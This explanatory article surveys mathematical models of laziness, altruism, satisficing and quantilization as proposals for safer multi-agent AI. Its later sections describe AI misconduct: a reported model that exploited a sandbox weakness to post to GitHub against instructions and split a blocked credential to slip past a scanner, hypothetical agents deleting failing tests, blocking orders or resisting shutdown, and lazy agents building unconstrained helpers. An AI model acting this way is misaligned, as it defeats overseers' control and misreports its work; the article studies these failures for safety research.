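# Mathematical models of laziness, selfishness and cooperation for safe multi-agent AI

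## The three traits and the games they are tested in

Economists and game theorists model laziness through a penalty on effort, selfishness through the weight a person puts on other people's payoffs, and cooperation through a rule that makes helping worthwhile. Researchers in AI safety have taken an interest in these models because AI systems increasingly work as agents, which choose actions towards a goal, and because developers now run many agents side by side. They hope that traits which make people fairly safe to live with could do the same for groups of AI agents.

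In the LessWrong post *Laziness in AI*, Henage (2022) argued that few people try to seize power because most like comfort, dislike hard work and are content to do roughly what everyone else is doing, and that intelligence has little to do with it. He wondered whether an AI could have the same disposition, perhaps through a penalty on hard work. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that lazy humans are, from a certain point of view, "very safe to be around" but disputes that the trait would carry over to AI. Another page of the companion, *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, gives one reason for doubt. Many people who seem lazy perk up and grab resources when they play a board game, and most of them have never had the chance to make a billion dollars with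 little effort, so their apparent lack of ambition may partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

The contrasting case is an agent that pursues its goal without such slack. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. These behaviours would not need to be programmed in, because they follow from having a goal at all: a robot that is switched off cannot win games. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the usual argument also requires the AI to care enough about some outcome that power would help bring about. Limited ambition, if anyone could build it in, would directly undermine that premise.

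### Utility, maximisers and equilibrium

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. At least when the list of outcomes is finite, some utility function describes an agent's preferences as long as the agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never run in a circle. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a maximiser would choose a coin toss that gives a utility of 10 or 0, and so 5 on average, over a certain utility of 4.

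The definition does not specify which outcomes have high utility, so a maximiser can be idle or generous if its utility function assigns high values to rest or other people's welfare.

When several maximisers share an environment, each one's best action depends on what the others do. The standard tool for analysing this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, provided players may choose their moves at random with set probabilities. He also pointed out that no equilibrium includes a dominated strategy, one that leaves a player worse off than some alternative whatever the other players do. His theory assumes that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

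An equilibrium is stable by definition, but it can be bad for every player. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

### The traits as terms in a formula

Write π_i for the payoff that agent i receives from a game or task, in points or money. The agent's utility U_i, which is what it maximises, can contain other things as well:

U_i = π_i − c × e_i + w × (the sum of the other agents' payoffs)

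Here e_i is the agent's effort, which might stand for work, energy or computation, and c is the cost the agent attaches to each unit of effort. The altruism weight w is how much the agent values one unit of another's payoff relative to one unit of its own.

A lazy agent has a large c. A selfish agent has w = 0, so it is indifferent to others, whereas an agent that wants to harm them has a negative w. The designer can produce cooperation by giving the agent a positive w, or by leaving w at zero and changing the rules of the game so that a selfish agent profits from cooperating, for example by repeating the game or attaching payments to good conduct. Limited ambition can also be modelled by keeping the formula and changing how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold and does not look for the best one.

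Suppose a task takes 5 units of effort and brings 4 points each to the agent that does it and to a colleague. The pair gains 8 points for 5 units of effort, so the task is worth doing. An agent with effort cost c = 1 and altruism weight w = 0 gets 4 − 5 = −1, so it leaves the task alone. If w rises to 0.5, the sum becomes 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 and the agent does the work. A bonus of 2 for finishing the task has the same effect with w still at 0, since 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. But if the effort cost doubles to c = 2, the agent with w = 0.5 gets 4 − 10 + 2 = −4 and stays idle, because its laziness outweighs its altruism.

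Economists already apply this sort of formula to AI labour. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, propose that an AI agent's utility rises with the quality of its work and falls with the resources, such as computing power, that it uses. They compare the agent to a student on a group project with a shared grade, for whom "rational laziness" can be the best policy when effort is burdensome and the professor cannot see who did what. They acknowledge that it may seem odd to call technology lazy or selfish. Their more specific version, in which the agent maximises payment minus cost, also rests partly on treating the agent and the company that sells it as one party. The company has an interest in saving on computation, but its model may not acquire that interest through training.

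### Two players: the prisoner's dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prisoners. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

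| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A player whose utility is simply its own payoff therefore defects, without having to guess what the other will do or even assume that the other is rational. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so cooperation is a dominated strategy for both. Nash observed that such a strategy cannot appear in any equilibrium, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

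The payoffs also ensure that two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. Cooperating is therefore the best joint plan even when the players meet many times.

Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded the game as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games. It matters for AI design because two agents can each reason perfectly and still fail to obtain most of the available value, and making either of them smarter doesn't change the payoffs.

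### Ten players: the public goods game

Most joint work involves more than two parties, and for that case economists use the public goods game. Take ten players with one unit each. Every player decides how much of that unit to put in a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing. If g_i is what player i gives, the payoff is

π_i = 1 − g_i + 0.3 × (the sum of all ten contributions)

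A player who gives one unit gets back 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. The loss is the same whether the other nine players give everything or nothing, so giving zero dominates every other choice, and in the only equilibrium nobody gives anything. Yet each unit given returns 0.3 to each of the ten players, or 3 in total.

| What the players do | Payoff to a giver | Payoff to a non-giver |
|---|---|---|
| All ten give | 3 | – |
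| Nine give, one does not | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| One gives, nine do not | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Nobody gives | – | 1 |

A player that keeps its unit while the others contribute theirs is free-riding, because it still takes a share of the joint result. If the unit is an hour of work, the game also describes shirking in a team.

Whether the game poses a dilemma depends on the ratio of the multiplier to the group size. If the pot is tripled and split between two players, each unit given returns 1.5 to the giver, so even a selfish player gives everything. With ten players the return is 0.3, and with a hundred it is 0.03, though each unit given still adds three units to the pot. Adding agents to a team under a fixed sharing rule therefore weakens each agent's private incentive to contribute, even if the agents' traits stay the same.

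Human subjects seldom play this equilibrium. In laboratory versions people usually give something, and the typical contribution shrinks as the same group repeats the game. Contributions also depend on the multiplier. In groups of 40 with a multiplier of 1.03, almost nobody was still giving after a few rounds, while with a multiplier of 1.3 the average contribution was around half of what players had, although giving reduced the giver's own payoff in both cases. So people do not choose solely on the basis of their own monetary payoff. They may care about the others, expect some return for generosity, or dislike being the one who holds back, and we cannot tell which from the contributions alone.

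### Cooperative behaviour and cooperative motives

The same ambiguity arises with AI agents. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) start from the usual distinction between cooperating out of altruism and cooperating because it serves one's own interests. They argue that many mechanisms often produce similar behaviour, and propose experiments to tell them apart.

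In the task with the bonus, an agent with w = 0.5 and an agent with w = 0 plus a bonus of 2 both do the work and both get a utility of 1, so an observer who sees only finished tasks cannot distinguish them. Such an experiment therefore has to change the incentives. The selfish agent stops if the bonus is withdrawn, whereas if the colleague's gain is removed instead, the altruistic agent stops and the selfish one continues for its bonus. This difference matters for safety because the agents may act differently in conditions that nobody tested. Cooperation that depends on a payment lasts only as long as the payment does, and an altruism weight can also fail if the agent has learned to apply it only in the situations that came up in training.

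Language models can understand the payoffs in a game without acting on them. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) put five models in situations where the action that helps the group can be a private loss. Four of the models identified the order of the payoffs correctly every time, and the fifth did so 99.7% of the time. Two of the four, Muse and Fable, still chose the socially useful action more than half the time at every payoff setting sampled. Understanding the payoffs evidently did not make these two models selfish, but their choices do not show that they were altruistic either, since a trained habit of caution would produce the same behavior.

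Perrault and Wilder raise a further difficulty that has no close human parallel. The formula for U_i assumes a clear line between an agent's own payoff and everyone else's, but it isn't obvious where that line falls for AI agents. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, "selfish" could mean that each copy pursues its own payoff or that each pursues the payoff of all thousand.

### Where an AI agent's objective comes from

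In reinforcement learning, a program scores the agent's actions with a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more of it. A designer can therefore write a trait into the reward and observe the effect. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) did this in Cleanup, a simulated environment where agents must stop gathering apples to clean the river that the apples depend on. The agents contributed more as the selfishness coefficient in their reward fell from 0.9 to 0.1. Language models get their objectives less directly. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, and a user then adds instructions in ordinary language. Nobody writes down a utility function at any stage, so such a function can at best describe how the finished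 model behaves. The instructions may also call for behaviour that the payoffs don't reward. In the experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits itself, but is instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole group. Sharing information doesn't affect the sender's own payoff, so only the instruction gives it a reason to share. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think AI has an advantage over human workers because developers can program or train its "utility", though they concede that its response to incentives is less clear and depends on that training. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion is far more pessimistic, and argues that developers can only point a model in a rough direction and hope that the result lands near what they had in mind.

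### Why a group is a separate problem

Most safety research has so far set these questions aside. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that the vast majority of it considers a single AI system, often with a single human, and warns that several agents together can show capabilities or goals that none of them has alone. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use a small game to argue that giving every agent the right objective does not guarantee a good outcome for the group.

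Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and humans care only about this overall quality. Each agent's utility is the overall quality plus a bonus: 4 points for the agent that chose the lower level, or 2 points each if they chose the same. If both start at 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other now gets only 6 and does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 5 + 4 = 9. The first then does best at 4, and so on down. The process stops only when both are at 0, the game's only equilibrium, where each agent gets 2 and the service is worthless. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would converge to this equilibrium if they considered only the agent's own utility.

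The same result holds however long the scale is, so the bonus can be small enough, relative to the scale, for the agents to count as almost perfectly aligned. If quality runs from 0 to 700 instead of 0 to 7, a bonus of 4 is tiny compared with what is at stake, but each agent still gains by going one step below the other, and the service still ends at zero.

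## Laziness as a cost on effort

A constant charge for every unit of effort is easy to work with, but people's reluctance grows as they near their limits. Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, use a formula with this property. A reward R that takes effort E has the utility

U = R − a × E / (1 − E)

E is the person's effort as a fraction of their maximum, from 0 to 1, and a is their laziness. Raising effort from 10% to 20% of the maximum adds 0.14 to E / (1 − E), while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 5, about 36 times as much.

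Suppose someone can choose between a reward of 2 for an effort of 0.2 and a reward of 6 for an effort of 0.8. The easy option has a utility of 2 − 0.25a and the hard one 6 − 4a. These are equal when a is about 1.07, so a utility maximiser takes the hard option if a is below that value and the easy one if it is above.

Real people are less consistent than that, so Devaine and Daunizeau add a softmax rule, which turns the utilities into probabilities:

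P(hard) = exp(β × U_hard) / (exp(β × U_hard) + exp(β × U_easy))

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person behaves more and more like a maximiser.

| Laziness a | Utility of easy option | Utility of hard option | Chance of hard option, β = 1 | Chance of hard option, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 4 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2 | 56% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2 | 3% | almost 0% |

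With β = 1, even the laziest person in the table takes the hard option about 3 times in 100. An AI agent that made thousands of choices this way would therefore take the hard option many times, even though it usually avoided it.

Devaine and Daunizeau tested 56 people, using a grip device to measure effort as a share of each person's maximum force. The participants chose between a small payment for squeezing at 10% of their maximum and a larger one for squeezing harder, and made similar choices about delay and risk. They then predicted the choices of what they were told was an earlier participant but was a computer program with a preset attitude, and finally made their own choices again. At first their predictions were more accurate when the program shared their attitude, but this gap closed with practice. Their own choices moved towards the program's when its attitude differed from theirs.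 These tests pooled effort with delay and risk, so they are not specific to laziness, but they fit the researchers' view that a person's value of a is partly a belief about how much effort is sensible, which people revise by watching others. AI agents that learned in this way might not stay as lazy as their designer made them.

Another experiment casts doubt on the way the formula separates reward from effort. In *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, Bioud, Tasu and colleagues (2022) showed people treadmill routes paired at random with payments of up to €5, and asked them to estimate the energy each route would take. People gave higher estimates for better-paid routes. The researchers suggest that this bias may lead people to give up on valuable goals that take less effort than they expect. If so, human laziness includes an extra reluctance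 to pursue the most tempting goals, and an AI that calculated R and E separately would lack it.

The formula's most troublesome feature for AI is that E is relative to the agent's own capacity, so a fixed amount of laziness restrains an agent less as its capacity grows. A job that takes 80% of an agent's capacity costs it 4a. If the capacity quadruples, the same job takes 20% and costs 0.25a. With a = 2 and a reward of 6 for the job, the agent's net payoff rises from −2 to 5.5. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point informally, saying that a smarter and better-resourced mind gets more done with the same effort.

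### Charging for computation

For a software agent, effort mostly means computation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) adds computation to game theory. Each player chooses a program to play the game, and the player's utility depends on the outcome and on a complexity score for the players' programs. The score can represent running time, memory, code length or the effort of searching for a better strategy.

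In their opening example, a player sees a large odd number and can say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. If the computation costs more than $1, declining is better than calculating. Declining is also better than guessing. Roughly one in 35 odd numbers of around 100 binary digits is prime, so a player who always said "not prime" would lose about $27 on average. An effort cost can thus make an agent decline a hard question and accept a modest, safe payoff, which is what people who want lazy AI hope for.

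The results are more mixed when two players face such penalties on effort. If two people play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, standard theory predicts that they will defect throughout. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Pass show that a small penalty for using memory can change this. Under the strategy of tit for tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but that requires memory to count the rounds. In their game, the late defection gains 2 points, discounted by a factor δ for each round. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, the gain is 2 × 0.9^50, or about 0.01. A memory penalty of 0.02 exceeds this gain, so tit for tat by both players becomes a Nash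 equilibrium. With 10 rounds, the gain is 0.70 and the same penalty is too small. If only one player is penalized for using memory, there is an equilibrium in which the other defects in the last round while the penalized player still plays tit for tat.

Effort costs can leave a game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose that randomising costs 2 and a fixed move costs 1. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and costs less, so neither player randomises. But every fixed move loses to another fixed move, so one player always wants to switch. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly natural conditions if randomising is free. Still, a designer who adds effort costs to a group of agents can't assume that their behaviour will stabilise.

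The framework also makes the generous assumption that players know the cost of every program and incur no cost in working out which one to use. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a suitable choice of costs could make almost any behaviour optimal by making everything else expensive enough. A safety designer could use this to make a desired behaviour optimal, but only if the added cost applies to every alternative the agent has.

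### Proposals for a lazy AI

In his post, Henage suggested that at any given time half of an AI's utility should depend on not working above some threshold in the next hour. An AI that stayed within the threshold would secure 50% of its possible utility in the first hour, 75% by the end of the second and 87.5% by the end of the third.

The hourly shares (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, so nothing remains for the task. Suppose the designer sets aside 0.2 for a task that takes one hour of hard work, and divides the other 0.8 among the hours in the same way. The agent would lose 0.4 by working hard in the first hour, which is more than the task is worth. It would lose 0.1 in the third hour and less than 0.001 in the tenth. The agent therefore waits a few hours and then works as hard as it likes. If the shares start afresh every hour, so that the coming hour always counts for half, the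 agent keeps putting off the hard work and may never begin. Neither version gives a steady, moderate level of effort.

A commenter on Henage's post proposed penalising energy use instead. An AI that values smiling faces could speak kindly to people or wire up their facial muscles. Wiring everybody would take far more energy, so the penalty would favour kindness. The commenter also suggested penalising the computation used for planning, which would favour simple plans that people could more easily understand and respond to. The commenter thought that such penalties would help but offer no guarantees. They protect people only if the harmful plan takes more energy or computation than the alternatives, and a short message that sets off a disaster takes very little energy to send.

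A stricter design rewards the agent for resting. In each time step, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its task is complete and it is dormant, and 0 otherwise. This removes the incentive to keep improving a finished job, because the agent gets no reward while it is active.

Rewarding an agent for staying dormant can give it a motive to avoid new tasks and resist being switched off. Suppose an agent has just finished a job, earns 1 unit of reward for each idle step, and adds up its rewards over the next 100 steps. If nobody disturbs it, it collects 100. If its owner gives it a new task that takes 10 steps, it collects 90. Once the order arrives, doing the job is the quickest way back to the reward, but until then the agent is better off if no order comes. Spending one step blocking its incoming messages would lose it 1 unit but prevent the loss of 10. It would lose even more from a permanent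 shutdown if the reward stopped.

The designer could compensate the agent with 10 points for accepting the new task. But the agent would have a reason to avoid orders if the compensation were too small, and to solicit them if it were too large. An agent that cared only about the current step would have no reason to block future orders, but it would also have no reason to start a job whose reward is ten steps away.

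### Building a harder worker

All these schemes penalise measured effort, which is usually the agent's own. Suppose a job is worth 15 to an agent. Doing it takes 10 units of effort, and building a helper that will do it takes 2. At an effort cost of 1 per unit, the agent gets 15 − 10 = 5 from doing the job and 15 − 2 = 13 from building the helper. If the designer doubles the effort cost, these values become −5 and 11. For any cost between 1.5 and 7.5 per unit, the agent refuses to do the job itself but builds a helper to do it. Making the agent lazier increases the advantage of delegation, and the helper will have no effort cost of its own unless the agent makes the extra effort to include one.

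The central objection in *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is that a lazy AI might create another AI to do its work. The page gives the example of a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hand over all the work. The objection doesn't depend on a strong dislike of work, since an AI that merely stopped once the job was done might find delegation just as easy. The page adds that a lazy AI would not mind modifying itself to "cure" its laziness if it could do so lazily enough.

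The objection is a thought experiment that assumes a capable helper takes little effort to build. That is false for most people, but close to true for a software agent that can start a copy of itself or call another model with a line of text. The point about self-modification is weaker because it depends on how the designer has represented laziness. An agent whose utility subtracts all of its own future effort would have a reason to stay lazy, since it would count the extra work it would do without its laziness as a loss. A satisficer, which only checks whether an option is good enough, would have no such reason, though either agent could still build the helper.

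Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training could produce robust laziness. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that developers could train a language model to act like a lazy, easily satisfied person and to refuse some temptations to build harder-working servants. Developers could even, at great expense, build practice environments that penalised a model for trying too hard. They predict that the result would be "a surface patch" and would not last in an AI capable of something like curing cancer. They argue that a mind that simply pushes towards a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, avoids building anything that pushes harder, and keeps to this as it changes itself. They present this as a lesson from past research on the problem but report no experiment that tests it.

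### Charging for thought

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* is more hopeful. An embedded agent thinks inside the world it acts on, for instance on a physical chip, so its utility function can include a penalty for thinking. The paper notes that living things already face such a penalty because thinking uses energy, and that people trade off mental effort against other burdens, including physical pain.

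The post illustrates the effect with a slot machine that prints tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player pays for every ticket but can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far shows x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and by (1 − x)/2 on average when it does, so the expected gain from one more ticket is (1 − x)²/2. The player should stop once this falls below the price c, which happens when x exceeds 1 − √(2c). At a price of 0.02, the player stops at the first ticket above 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. At a price of 0.08, the threshold drops to 0.6.

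An agent that loses utility for each plan it considers is in the same position. It is still a maximiser, but its best strategy is to take the first plan above a threshold and stop looking. This makes it less likely to search long enough to find an extreme plan that exploits a mistake in its instructions. It might also switch itself off when further thought is no longer worthwhile. Because the mildness follows from the utility function, the agent might have no reason to remove it.

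The post concedes that an agent could avoid the penalty on thinking by delegating it. It is hard to define a penalty that covers thinking by the agent's helpers and successors without also covering all the future thinking that people do as a result of its actions. A commenter raised the same worry about an agent that builds a copy of itself without the constraint. The author replied that even a poor penalty can offer some protection against this. Until the agent delegates, the penalty still applies to its search for a plan, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If few good-enough plans involve delegation, it will probably pick a harmless one.

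The protection weakens over time, a limitation also stated in the post. After a full escape, the agent has no penalty on thinking and goes back to maximising. If the chance of escape is one in a thousand at each step, the cumulative chance is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. If a thousand independent agents take one step each, the chance that at least one escapes is also 63%. A partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking, which makes further escape more likely, so the change from mild to extreme behaviour could be sudden.

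A penalty on computation is at least easy to build. Alex Graves's "adaptive computation time", which the post cites, lets a neural network decide how long to compute and penalises it for the time it takes. But the penalty covers only that network's own steps, not work done by a helper. Another commenter suggested penalising the use of negentropy, roughly the usable order that every physical process consumes, on the grounds that this would truly bound the system. This would cover a helper's work too, though somebody would still have to decide which agent to penalise for it.

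### Low ambition and corner-cutting

People use "lazy" for two dispositions with very different consequences. An agent with low ambition aims for little and leaves the rest of the world alone, while a corner-cutter looks for the least work that will get the full reward.

An effort cost can easily lead an agent to cut corners. Suppose a coding agent gets 10 points when a program passes all its tests. Repairing the fault takes 8 units of effort, and deleting the failing test takes 1. With no effort cost, the agent is indifferent between the two. If each unit of effort costs 1 point, the repair nets 2 points and the deletion nets 9, so the agent prefers to delete the test.

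The same penalty can make an honest agent careless. In another example, Halpern and Pass consider someone who must guess which of two states the world is in and who incurs a penalty for each piece of evidence they read. Suppose each piece is right 80% of the time, a correct guess is worth 1, and the person must decide in advance how many pieces to read. If the penalty is 0.01 a piece, the best choice is to read seven, which gives the right answer 97% of the time. If it is 0.05, the best choice is to read one, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. They use the example to explain why people put too much weight on first impressions. An AI agent that saved effort this way when reviewing safety reports would miss faults.

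A penalty on effort may discourage an AI from seizing power, which is hard work, but it makes the AI safer only if the shortcuts it takes are harmless. If the easiest way to get a high score is to deceive a reviewer or switch off a monitor, the penalty pushes the agent towards doing so.

### Effort settings and persistent agents

Commercial language models already have an "effort" setting, though it works quite differently from the a in the formula. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists up to five levels, from low to max. The level influences how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) Claude uses for thinking, answering and using tools. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Claude will still think about a sufficiently hard problem even at a low effort level. A separate setting puts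 a hard limit on total output. OpenAI's developer guide describes a similar pair of controls. One guides how much a model thinks, and the other cuts the response off at a fixed number of tokens, sometimes before the user sees any answer.

The effort setting lets users trade quality for speed and cost. Neither company presents it as a safety measure, but its effects include both kinds of laziness. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, which covers the company's coding agent, at lower effort Claude would rather ask the user for more context than spend tokens working something out. At higher effort it does more before checking in. Low effort therefore involves the user sooner, which helps with oversight. But at low effort Claude also reads fewer files and verifies less. According to the documentation, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models,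 is more likely to skip a check or stop early in long agent tasks when set to low effort. Tokens also don't fully measure effort, since a one-line command can start a computation that runs for days.

A model that tries too hard causes different problems, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this model often kept trying.

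In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that let it post to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that step. Their readiness to quit had been an unintended safeguard, although they may also have lacked the skill to break out of the sandbox.

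In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. When a scanner blocked an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. So an agent that is lazy about its task can still work hard at a shortcut.

A high enough effort cost might have made the model abandon the GitHub submission after a few minutes. It would probably also have made the model give up on the geometry problem, because an hour of effort costs the same whether the agent spends it on mathematics or on escaping from its sandbox. OpenAI instead paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations,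 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported seeing no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks since.

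## Agents that stop at good enough

A maximiser that is penalised for effort stops once more work would gain it less than the penalty. The economist Herbert Simon described a simpler stopping rule in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He thought that people often settle for an option that meets their needs, and called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A house seller who accepts the first offer above £300,000 is satisficing, even if a later buyer would have paid more.

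For an AI agent, the rule is to accept an action a if

E[U(a)] ≥ t

where E[U(a)] is the action's expected utility and t is the threshold. If utility is the number of paperclips made and t is 9, the agent is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The rule doesn't specify which acceptable action the agent takes. The LessWrong post *Aligned AI Needs Slack* argues that an AI indifferent between many states of the world would have no incentive to trick its creators. A commenter replied that it would have no incentive not to trick them either. If an AI gets a utility of 3 whatever happens, its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The behaviour of a satisficer with a low threshold depends on tie-breaking almost as much. Such an agent is fairly safe if it takes the most ordinary acceptable action, and much less safe if it picks at random from all the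 acceptable ones.

The rule also permits gambles that will almost certainly fail. A 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, which exceeds the threshold of 9. A designer could prevent this by capping the utility at 9 paperclips, which makes the gamble almost worthless. But the agent would still be maximising, and because it can never be completely certain that it has 9 paperclips, it would always have a reason to count them again.

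### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by turning into a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well as the satisficer, so a satisficer with a plan that clears the threshold could instead become a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. This is easier when the plan is complicated and self-modification is simple.

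The argument shows that the satisficing rule doesn't prevent a satisficer from turning itself into a maximiser. A satisficer that already meets its threshold doesn't need to change, and whether it does depends on how it breaks ties. One of Armstrong's commenters found a case where the satisficer does have to change. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips. A game show tosses a coin and gives her 8 if she loses. If she wins, it offers her 9, and if she turns those down it gives her 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and get 10, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can therefore reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser.

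Other commenters pointed out that Sally has this problem only because she judges one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would choose "refuse the 9" without any rewriting. But she would then behave as a maximiser would in this game, so the ability to commit does little to make her safer. Armstrong concluded that designers should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless very well-specified criteria forbid this sort of change. That seems too strong for a satisficer with many easy, harmless ways of reaching its threshold, though it is fair for one with a demanding target.

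A threshold that one agent can easily meet can become hard to meet in a group. Ten agents that each need 8 units from a shared supply of 100 can all have enough. Fifteen such agents need 120, so some must go short, and an agent that can't reach its threshold by ordinary means has to consider others, such as taking a neighbour's share.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed a rule that specifies how an agent chooses among good options. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original weights.

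Suppose that an agent has to raise money for a school, and that its trusted distribution includes a very small chance of fraud.

| Action | Money raised | Trusted distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake sale | 10 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Raffle | 20 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Letters to donors | 50 | 9.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Fraud | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| **Average raised** | | **17.95** | **59.50** | **1,000** |

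The best 10% of the distribution consists of the fraud and the letters. The quantilizer raises over three times as much as the trusted distribution. It commits fraud 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the trusted distribution and 100% for the maximiser.

That tenfold increase is the most that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can cause. Write γ(a) for the probability that the trusted distribution gives to action a, and P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding the worst actions and scaling up the rest multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now let h(a) be the harm that the action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

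expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

The bound holds even if the designer does not know what h is, so it covers harms that nobody has thought of, provided that actions drawn from the trusted distribution seldom cause them.

A quantilizer also gets the most expected utility of any rule with this guarantee. If a rule gave an action a probability above γ(a)/q, a harm caused only by that action could break the bound. So any rule with the guarantee must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within that limit because it gives the best actions the full γ(a)/q until the probabilities add up to 1.

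Even with the guarantee, quantilizing can be worse than imitation, which means sampling from the trusted distribution unchanged. Carey compares the two in *When to use quantilization*. Suppose the fraud does hidden harm worth 2,000. Imitation then has an expected harm of 2 and a net value of about 16, while the quantilizer has an expected harm of 20 and a net value of 39.5. If the harm is 5,000, imitation is worth about 13 and the quantilizer only 9.5. Quantilizing is worthwhile only where actions that people take fairly often are much better than the average action.

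Carey also shows that the bound depends on hidden effects being harmful or neutral. If an ordinary action is equally likely to do enormous hidden good or enormous hidden harm, the two cancel out on average when a person acts. But a quantilizer might select the harmful half, with no limit on the loss, so only imitation has a guarantee in that case. Carey thinks this problem affects fully general, autonomous tasks, whose effects can spread unpredictably, and leaves it to experiments to settle whether important narrower tasks are any better.

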